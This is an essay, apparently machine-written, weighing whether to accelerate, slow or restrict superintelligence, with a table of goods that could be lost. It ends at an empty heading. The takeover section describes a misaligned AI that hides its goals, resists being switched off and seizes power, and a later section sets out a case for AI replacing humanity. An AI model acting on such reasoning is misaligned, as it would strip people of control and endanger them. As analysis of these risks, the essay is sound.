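# Whether to accelerate, slow or restrict the development of superintelligence when it would cost things humans value

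## The choice and the terms in which it is made

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes a marked rise in the number of such efforts. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and make nearly everyone richer. It might also kill everyone, or leave people alive in a world where their work and decisions are barely needed. If superintelligence would mean losing things that people value, should humanity pursue it, delay it, restrict it or give it up?

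Definitions of superintelligence differ in detail. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe it as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across the economy. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines it as a system that rapidly learns to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, excluding those, like noughts and crosses, where people are already near the best possible performance. Some experts reserve the term for a machine that surpasses all of humanity combined. All of these definitions require breadth, so a program that outdoes every mathematician but cannot tell which question deserves a year's work does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the earlier, roughly human-level stage.

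### What could be lost, and what anyone could do about it

Valued goods are anything people have reason to want to preserve, such as lives, self-government, work, relationships, cultures, the human species and the natural world. Superintelligence threatens them in two ways.

An entailed loss comes with superintelligence even when it works as intended. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, except where customers want something made by hand. If patients do better with machine surgeons, human surgeons lose their place in the world even though nothing has malfunctioned. A risked loss happens only if something goes wrong. The standard example is human extinction caused by a system that nobody controls.

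The distinction between risked and entailed losses matters because safety research can reduce the first but not the second. Where the line falls is disputed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of November 2026, warns that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that pursues what its makers intended) may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If that is right, building AI above some level of capability would entail the loss of self-government, and better engineering could not prevent it.

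There are three options. Accelerating means building superintelligence sooner, for instance by giving developers computing power they would otherwise have to wait for. Slowing means delaying it while still intending to build it. The AI company Anthropic, for example, put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Restricting means banning or capping some kinds of system, temporarily or permanently. Examples include OpenAI's proposal to cap how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a permanent ban that would give up superintelligence altogether. A proposal can fit more than one category. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a treaty with no end date that bans building it, yet they seem to favour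 building it eventually, after a very long delay.

Many of the calculations in this debate also assume a launch, a single moment at which superintelligence goes into full use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but concedes that superintelligence may instead arrive through a series of incremental advances and deployments. He thinks the reasoning still applies. It mostly does, but it leaves out how gradual development could make stopping easier or harder. People might see trouble and stop halfway, or they might fail to notice the last point at which they could stop.

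### Whose losses count, and which dangers

On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the value of all possible future lives counts, whoever lives them. If a fifty-year delay made the eventual launch much safer, a woman of seventy would still probably die before the arrival of medicine that might have saved her. On the person-affecting view, her death and those of most adults now alive weigh heavily against waiting. On the impersonal view, those deaths are weighed against the lives of everyone who could live in the centuries afterwards, and the delay seems a small loss.

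Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition covers a machine-run tyranny that people could never escape or reform, even if it killed nobody, but not a war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild.

A further distinction concerns how danger arrives. State risk accumulates with each year spent in a condition, while transition risk is danger run once, in passing to a new one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which has "step risk" where Toby Ord's *The Precipice* has "transition risk". Bostrom's illustration is a patient with severe heart disease. Every day without surgery carries a small chance of death, and the operation carries a large chance, once. Small annual dangers add up faster than they seem to: if the world ran a 0.2% risk of extinction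 every year, the total over fifty years would come to about 9.5%, close to the danger of a single launch with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. (Both figures are invented for the illustration.)

### A small gamble

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a man with 40 years left to live can take a treatment that has an 80% chance of giving him 60 years instead and a 20% chance of killing him at once. His expected remaining life with the treatment is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48 years. Without it he has 40, so on expected value he should accept. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of death, since two thirds of 60 is 40.

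Many sensible people would refuse, and they need not have miscalculated. They may care more about the forty years they have than about the twenty they might gain. Some of what is at stake also isn't measured in years. A person might prefer a shorter life in a self-governing country to a longer one without a say in government. This calculation can't settle that person's choice until somebody decides how many years of life a vote is worth.

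If eight billion people each took the treatment separately, about 1.6 billion would die and humanity would survive. A single launch of superintelligence with the same odds has the same expected number of deaths, but it also has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The two cases are equivalent in a person-affecting calculation that only adds up life-years. On the impersonal view, the difference is enormous because the single launch also puts every later generation at risk.

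Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed feature of the technology. So the choice is about how to build superintelligence as well as whether to build it. This is a fair correction to any calculation that uses a single number for the risk. But however careful developers are, some chance of failure remains at launch, and someone still has to judge whether it is low enough.

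### Doing nothing is also a choice

Forgoing superintelligence is also risky. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes, or some 62 million a year. Meanwhile the world stays exposed to other existential dangers, which he expects to grow as powerful technologies besides AI emerge. Nielsen worries about one of these dangers, engineered pathogens.

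Of the deaths that occur each day, only those that superintelligence would have prevented count as a harm of delaying it. Treatments take time to test and to reach patients, and some would arrive anyway through ordinary medicine and weaker AI. Deaths that occur before superintelligence could have been launched don't count either. The remaining number could still be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that opened his campaign for a slower pace, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

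Nielsen's essay gives a reason to doubt the other half of Bostrom's point, the hope that superintelligence would reduce existing dangers. He thinks it would probably speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Making the system perfectly obedient would not prevent this if it obeyed a doomsday cult. If he is right, a successful launch could raise the state risk that people live with afterwards, so counting existing dangers as a reason not to wait also requires considering how a launch would change them.

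A government that does nothing in 2026, or postpones its decision, has in practice chosen to let the development of superintelligence continue, because it leaves companies to build at whatever pace competition sets. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### How the positions formed

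The worry predates any serious AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay titled "Can We Survive Technology?" In a passage that Nielsen quotes at length, he answered that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate and that "for progress there is no cure".

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would match and then overtake people within about half a century. He welcomed the prospect, regarding the robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the future. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was horrified by similar forecasts. His 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" argued for relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the knowledge itself was too dangerous to pursue. In *The Artilect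 War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who wanted to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it, and that the war between them would kill billions.

Bostrom moved the argument towards timing. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he argued that, from the impersonal view, even very long delays could be worth accepting if they lowered existential risk. In his 2026 paper, he takes the person-affecting view and concludes that launching fairly soon is often worth a high risk. The two papers address different questions, so the later one does not retract the earlier one.

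Public campaigns to restrain AI development began as chatbots became more capable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, and calls for outright prohibition followed in 2025. By late 2026 the heads of leading companies were also asking for some restraint on the pace of development.

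People still disagree about whether to slow, stop or accelerate AI development. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares only slowing down to driving a little slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop the car. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, observes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. One reason to hurry is the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, which Amadori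 and colleagues call the dominance doctrine.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

AI systems now do some scientific work at the edge of human ability but fail at a good deal of ordinary research. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits with no human input between rounds, some of them at least ten times better than published designs, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace (the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and that the use of AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up,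 as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Forecasts diverge widely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in response to METR's findings that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, as Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, less than a year away. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that agents at work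 inside OpenAI and Google fall far short of what such forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. In 2024 Nielsen guessed, without much confidence, that superintelligence was one to three decades off.

Some of these people are forecasting different events. Lifland is talking about loss of control and Mowshowitz about automated research, and either could come before a system that outdoes people at virtually everything. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks that need judgment, which METR has started to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is real evidence for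 the slower view, from an organisation whose other work has alarmed people. But models are changing fast, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that finding. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate may be in good time if Nielsen's guess is right, but would come far too late if Lifland's fear is borne out.

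## Listing what would be lost

To judge whether the benefits of a delay outweigh its downsides, people need a list of what it would protect. The list is more useful if it records, for each good, whether superintelligence would necessarily cause the loss or only risk it, whether people could undo the loss, whether anything could make up for it, and who would bear it.

If better machines replace surgeons, the surgeons necessarily lose their jobs. A hospital could reverse this by rehiring them the following year, but not after thirty years in which nobody trained as a surgeon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over, so training may stop early. A pension can replace the surgeons' income, though perhaps not their pride in being needed. The surgeons also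 bear the loss while patients get most of the gain, so a single net figure hides a transfer from one group to the other.

Self-government is harder to assess because "losing control" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, as when a town no longer understands its traffic system but can still decide to build a school. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if faulty software kept disrupting the food supply. The paper cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three kinds of AI systems: those that dominate people, those that undermine people's power to get what they want, and those that play the key role in deciding humanity's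 future. With the third kind, people could be rich and safe and still have lost any say in that future.

Put to six kinds of valued goods, the four questions get these answers, several of which are contested:

| What could be lost | Entailed or risked? | Can people undo it? | Can anything make up for it? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Risked | No | Not for the dead | Everyone, in a takeover; the poorest first, if necessities become unaffordable |
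| Human self-government | Risked in a takeover; perhaps entailed once institutions can run without people | Only while strikes, taxes and votes still carry weight | Wealth and safety might, for people who don't value a say for its own sake | Citizens first, then perhaps officials and owners, and everyone born later |
| Useful work and achievement | Largely entailed | In principle, but skills lapse | Income is replaceable; being needed may not be | Workers with displaced skills, later anyone who wants to be useful |
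| Relationships and culture | Some change is entailed; collapse is risked | With difficulty, once customs and habits have lapsed | New forms might, depending on who judges | People whose friends prefer machines; small cultures |
| The human species | Extinction is risked; gradual modification could be a choice | Not after extinction | Disputed, since it depends on the worth of any successors | Everyone alive, if it is sudden; otherwise mainly people who are never born |
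| The natural world | Risked, and likelier where few laws limit growth; deliberate redesign is also possible | Sometimes, slowly; rarely for extinct species | Substitutes may serve human users | Animals, people who live off the land, later generations |

### Sudden takeover by a misaligned system

In the best-known scenario, a single system seizes power. The first step comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) traces the idea from Good through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

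The machine's goals may also differ from those its makers intended. Engineers train a modern AI on huge amounts of data until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals line by line. They can't reliably tell from its internals what it would pursue in new conditions.

Even a modest goal could do harm if it were the wrong one, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Bostrom calls this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would benefit from more computers. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without any hostility toward them.

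Finally, a system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might behave well until then, because its makers would correct it if it misbehaved earlier. After that, people would survive only if its goals happened to allow it.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's version, argues that he never defines intelligence in a measurable way. This matters most at the last step, because nobody knows how large a lead in general reasoning would be enough to defeat an army that can cut off the electricity. In chess, by contrast, a large enough lead in skill all but guarantees victory.

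El Louadi and Ben Romdhane dispute the first step instead, arguing that no existing architecture has shown autonomous self-improvement. Their objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because METR has since found that AI use accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Even so, AI that helps researchers is some way short of AI that builds its successors unaided. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane rightly add that an opaque system is not necessarily scheming, but opacity also makes scheming hard to rule out.

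On this route, nearly everything on the list could be lost at once and permanently, with nobody left to compensate. But the argument depends on one system getting far ahead of all the others. If several advance together, the danger comes from competition among them.

### Competition that selects against costly human traits

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes how that might happen. AIs with no obligation to respect human life and property could outcompete the AIs that protect people, and then recycle human settlements into raw materials. The essay compares the unconstrained AIs to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that multiplied in a biologist's test tubes and lost whatever slowed their copying.

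Bostrom (2004) made the general argument earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution has a good record and will therefore keep leading somewhere good. The record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only planets where life survived have observers. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the rest would still find unbroken success in their own planet's history. And even if intelligence and complexity were bound to keep increasing, the things people value might not increase with them.

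In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of Bostrom's two scenarios, people upload their minds and live on as computer emulations of their brains. Uploads can copy themselves and swap parts. One upload replaces its own arithmetic with a rented module that works better, then does the same with its language skills, and eventually with the part that decides what to do with its life. Uploads that keep their minds whole lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody is there to enjoy this world, not that machines have replaced biological humans.

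In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, friendship, sport and love because constant drudgery is more advantageous. People evolved to enjoy these things because enjoying them was useful, but it may not stay useful.

Evolution tolerates some apparent waste. A peacock's tail persists because only a fit bird can sustain one, and dancing or wit may advertise human qualities in the same way. But Bostrom argues that advanced minds could do without such displays by having an auditor inspect them directly, much as a bank reads a borrower's statements instead of looking at his watch.

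He also finds little comfort in the fact that people today compete and still have time for parties. Average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly because children take years to raise and many people want few of them. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly. Unless something limited the copying, their numbers would grow until average income barely covered subsistence.

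Beings can lose the competition without dying out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that beings who keep their hobbies start with 99% of the world's wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while single-minded competitors start with 1% and increase it by 10%. The competitors own half of everything after about 61 years and 99% after about 122. By then the hobbyists have about eleven times their original wealth. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the competitors are using up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the hobbyists could keep their property for ever alongside such competitors.

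Bostrom thinks only coordinated control could prevent this. He argues that trying to stop the dangerous types from arising won't work, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to spread faster. The alternative is to change the incentives, perhaps by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their full range of interests. Markets would do too little of this on their own, because each person who wants such minds to exist in the distant future can leave others to fund them. A single country could do it, but it would fall behind countries that didn't, and the same selection would begin again among countries. Bostrom concludes that controlling evolution for long would take a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code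 with provisions for its own enforcement.

All this depends on evolution heading this way, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. He also allows that some hobbyists might survive by joining a winning alliance. He argues convincingly that good intentions in one place wouldn't be enough. But protecting art and leisure with a singleton, as he proposes, puts self-government at risk, because a singleton that went wrong would have no rivals to check it.

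People also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. The economist Robin Hanson tends to see a future of fiercely competing digital minds as not so bad, according to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged. Alexander replies that minds able to edit themselves and each other would remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of these maximises output.

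### Institutions that no longer need people

Ordinary companies compete as well, and they don't have to wait for uploading. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that does exactly what markets reward. He assumes that firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, so that firms which keep more of their earnings displace the others. In simplified form, he writes the earnings they keep as:

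RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the value of output, w the wage, L labour, K capital (including intelligent machines), i the rate of dividends and interest that households receive, δ depreciation and g net taxes. A firm's earnings reach people through wages, dividends and taxes, all of which reduce what the firm keeps. Say a firm produces 100, pays 60 in wages, 10 to investors and 10 in tax, and loses 10 to depreciation, which leaves it with 10. A rival that replaces its staff with machines costing an extra 30 keeps 40, four times as much to spend on expansion. A firm with no human owners to pay would keep even more, which is why Pueyo doubts that the wealthy would be safe. He allows that people might keep some jobs, because machines need scarce minerals and human bodies don't, but at wages that barely cover survival.

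His thought experiment is an extreme case because it removes nearly all legal limits on markets and nearly all technical limits on firms. A real government could tax the automated rival and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government might not do this, or might not keep doing it for long.

The argument starts with why the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. If machines did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and what workers want would shape the economy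 less. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than one that doesn't, and investors can see the difference.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that lives on the taxes of skilled workers has a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue. Rentier states depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state with AI profits to tax and automated police would need its citizens even less, and might hold elections but have little reason to heed them. The comparison is suggestive, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has stayed one.

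Culture depends on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins all its believers has tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, spread and select most stories and arguments, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models take on the character. Sydney did little harm, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show that the effects would be serious.

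Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who lived on those payments would lose their economic leverage over the state, which would gain leverage over them.

They call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet even basic needs. The hobbyists with 1% of the world's wealth are relatively disempowered, as long as food and land stay affordable. Bostrom argued in 2014 that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that the growth might be in online services while food stayed scarce, and that if other uses of land and energy drove up food prices, a tiny share would buy very little. *Dimensional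 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path from displaced labour to people who can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

The natural world faces similar pressure. Superintelligent firms might use far less energy for each product but make so many more products that their total environmental impact rose, which economists call a rebound effect. They might also learn to manufacture whatever makes a wild species worth selling, which would remove the commercial reason for conserving it.

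Throughout this process, each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. That is the main reason to suspect that superintelligence entails a loss of self-government, and it is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems won't be enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that the people in Kulveit and colleagues' account put up very little resistance. The account describes feedback that speeds up the decline but none that would slow it down. He points out that people act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could set off major social conflict before the technology is mature and change its course. He calls such a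 break a "social singularity".

Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and opinion. The disagreement is about timing, because resistance has to succeed while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. The AI employees' 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is the kind of reaction Jedlička expects, but its signatories describe the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to make resistance fail. Conflict would not necessarily save what people value either, and could destroy much of it.

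### What could go missing when everything works

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that humanity develops superintelligence safely and uses it well. People would then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's distinction between shallow redundancy, where machines have taken the jobs, and deep redundancy, where machines can do almost anything better, including a person's own self-improvement. People would not need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned their bodies while they slept, or to study if a machine could edit the knowledge into their brains. AI might even be better at parenting, as The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes.

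Bostrom recommends responding to shallow redundancy with a leisure culture that would teach people to live well without jobs. Deep redundancy worries him more. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. He suggests that having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a life its shape, and he wonders what would hold people together without such demands.

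He is still optimistic. He says that ending present miseries might be reason enough to want such a world, even before counting its pleasures, which could be far more intense than any that people know. People could also contemplate beauty and truth, and they could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers already do. Anyone can carry a ball to the hole by hand, but using a club is part of the golfer's goal, so nobody can do it for them. A person in utopia could likewise decide to climb a mountain without help from a machine.

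Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, also by Scott Alexander, asks how much of this would satisfy someone who wants to make a real difference. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to help. Alexander finds this gimmicky. He also doubts that sport would survive, because contests would have little point if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift in two years. Bostrom's better suggestions include religious rituals and honouring the wishes of dead ancestors, which nobody can hand over to a robot. But Alexander wonders what would be left of faith if superintelligent minds had worked out which religion, if any, was true.

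Alexander is most taken with an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. He adds that politics might also be a lasting source of purpose, since people would still have to decide, for example, whether to rescue a climber who agreed to go without rescue but then begs for it. But politics can supply real purpose only if people still govern themselves, and their debates won't decide anything if gradual disempowerment has already left their institutions without power.

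How much meaning would remain also depends on what makes a life meaningful. Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people can't do if their efforts are redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh lost meaning against gained pleasure, so readers can't tell whether the pleasure is adequate compensation. The objection is fair, and it also applies to anyone who puts a plain yes or no in the compensation column for work and achievement.

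Relationships may survive better, because people often want a particular person. A man may still want to see his daughter even if a machine would be better company, but she may not feel the same way about him. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, had a friend who still preferred discussing her problems with him to discussing them with an AI, but she preferred the AI to some of her other friends.

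A successful superintelligence might also change the natural world on purpose. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and insisting on preserving the ecosystem, predators included. Bostrom clearly finds this insistence perverse. Someone who values wilderness as it is would count such changes as a loss, though someone who cares chiefly about the suffering of prey might not.

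### Whether the losses are overstated

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) surveys 150 years of predictions of losses like these. In *Erewhon* (1872), the novelist Samuel Butler imagined that machines that took care of everything for people would leave them weak and physically degenerate. Other writers feared that people would become the machines' servants. Meanwhile, machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people found other things to do. Printing put scribes out of work, but it also made newspapers possible. Kulveit and colleagues cite American workers' share of national income to show how much the economy depends on people. That share held steady through a century of automation, so it is also good evidence that people adapt.

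In about 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his wealthy descendants would need to work only fifteen hours a week. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They have used most of the economic gains to consume more, including things that are valuable because other people lack them, like the world's largest yacht. People's wants have expanded, and so far this has kept them working more than Keynes expected.

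This record deserves weight, but it covers machines that took over some tasks and left the rest to people. If AI could do the rest as well, people who wanted more couldn't earn it by working. Adaptation can also hide a loss. The grandchildren of the last surgeons may be content, but that doesn't help the surgeons, and people who never had something good are poor judges of whether it mattered. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. Whether they have adapted successfully depends partly on whether one judges by their art or their self-government.

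The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a 2025 MIT study that reported less activity in brain regions associated with memory and creativity among people who relied on tools such as ChatGPT for writing. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that they permanently lost an ability. IQ scores have also stagnated or fallen in several developed countries, though the declines began before AI was in wide use. On useful work, OpenAI's figures for its research agents support the pessimists' view, while METR's tests of tasks that need judgment suggest that people still have plenty to do, for now.

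Healthy wages wouldn't prove that people were keeping their influence either. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as machines displace human labour, then collapse before automation is complete. A worker in the early years could reasonably think the pessimists were wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, which might reveal a loss of influence while pay was still rising.

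## Deciding whether successors could make up for the loss

If humanity died out, no humans would be left to compensate, so only other beings whose lives were worth having could make up for the loss. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. If successionists are right, launching a superintelligence that ended the human species might not be a disaster, and one of the main reasons for caution would be much weaker.

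### The argument for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures with much better lives. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that an artificial creature could fall in love or enjoy a proof. He also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be met. People have these defects because evolution favoured traits that helped them survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy.

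Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Almost any large policy changes who is born. If a government burns cheap coal for fifty years, for example, the policy affects where people work and whom they marry. The inhabitants of the hotter world of 2200 would never have existed without it, so they can't complain that it made them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should also accept a duty to improve the future. When each choice produces different people, making the future worse can only mean choosing the future with less well-being. If that is wrong, it is hard to see why choosing the future with more well-being should be optional.

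The remaining premise is that the land, energy and raw materials that support people could instead support artificial creatures that live better and need less. Shiller concludes that the right thing to do is to let these creatures have the planet. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also eliminate all animal life, since wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller rules out force and mass suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and its members would have their artificial descendants for company. Nobody would lose the right to have children, and Shiller leaves open whether people who refused to be replaced would be doing anything wrong. He would also accept a few small human communities that kept the species going.

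The case for replacement depends partly on the total view, which holds that the better future is the one with more total well-being. Suppose 8 billion people live at an average welfare of 60 on some scale, and the same resources could support 16 billion artificial creatures at 90. Replacement would triple the total, from 480 billion to 1,440 billion, but it would also raise the average by half. So the moral premise doesn't depend on the total view, and Shiller deliberately avoids choosing a theory of why future people matter. The premise about resources depends more on the total view, because the number of creatures counts in favour of replacement only if more good lives are better than fewer. Someone who holds the total view could also go further than Shiller, who asks for lives significantly better than human ones. They could prefer 40 billion artificial creatures at only 20, because the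 total would be 800 billion rather than 480 billion.

A strict person-affecting view blocks the argument, because humanity's extinction would benefit no one whose interests count under that view, and creatures that are never made lose nothing. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why burning the coal is wrong, which is much harder than rejecting Shiller's conclusion.

The claim that people would lose little by making way for artificial successors is weaker. Many people want grandchildren, or care about what will happen to their language, religion or unfinished work. According to Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that knowing extinction was imminent would detach people from much of what gives their lives value. Shiller could reply that artificial descendants would continue the work. That would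 console only people who saw the machines as their heirs, and nobody yet knows how many would.

Shiller also answers people who think a good life needs obstacles. He says designers could give artificial creatures as many obstacles as were good for them, and it would be strange if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Some people value the variety that humans add to the world, but he replies that designed minds could vary far more, and that the rest of the Earth could return to its natural state. This seems inconsistent with his footnote about animals. Others would rather improve people than replace them, and he answers that human bodies are hard to repair and would still need farmland.

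Some technologists hope people can become the successors themselves. In 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants" and should look for a successful way to merge with machines, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. In May 2026 he wrote that his company wanted to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The statements may be compatible, but merging would itself be a kind of succession if, as The Nation argues, uploaded minds would differ so much from biological humans as to be a new species.

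### Successionists today

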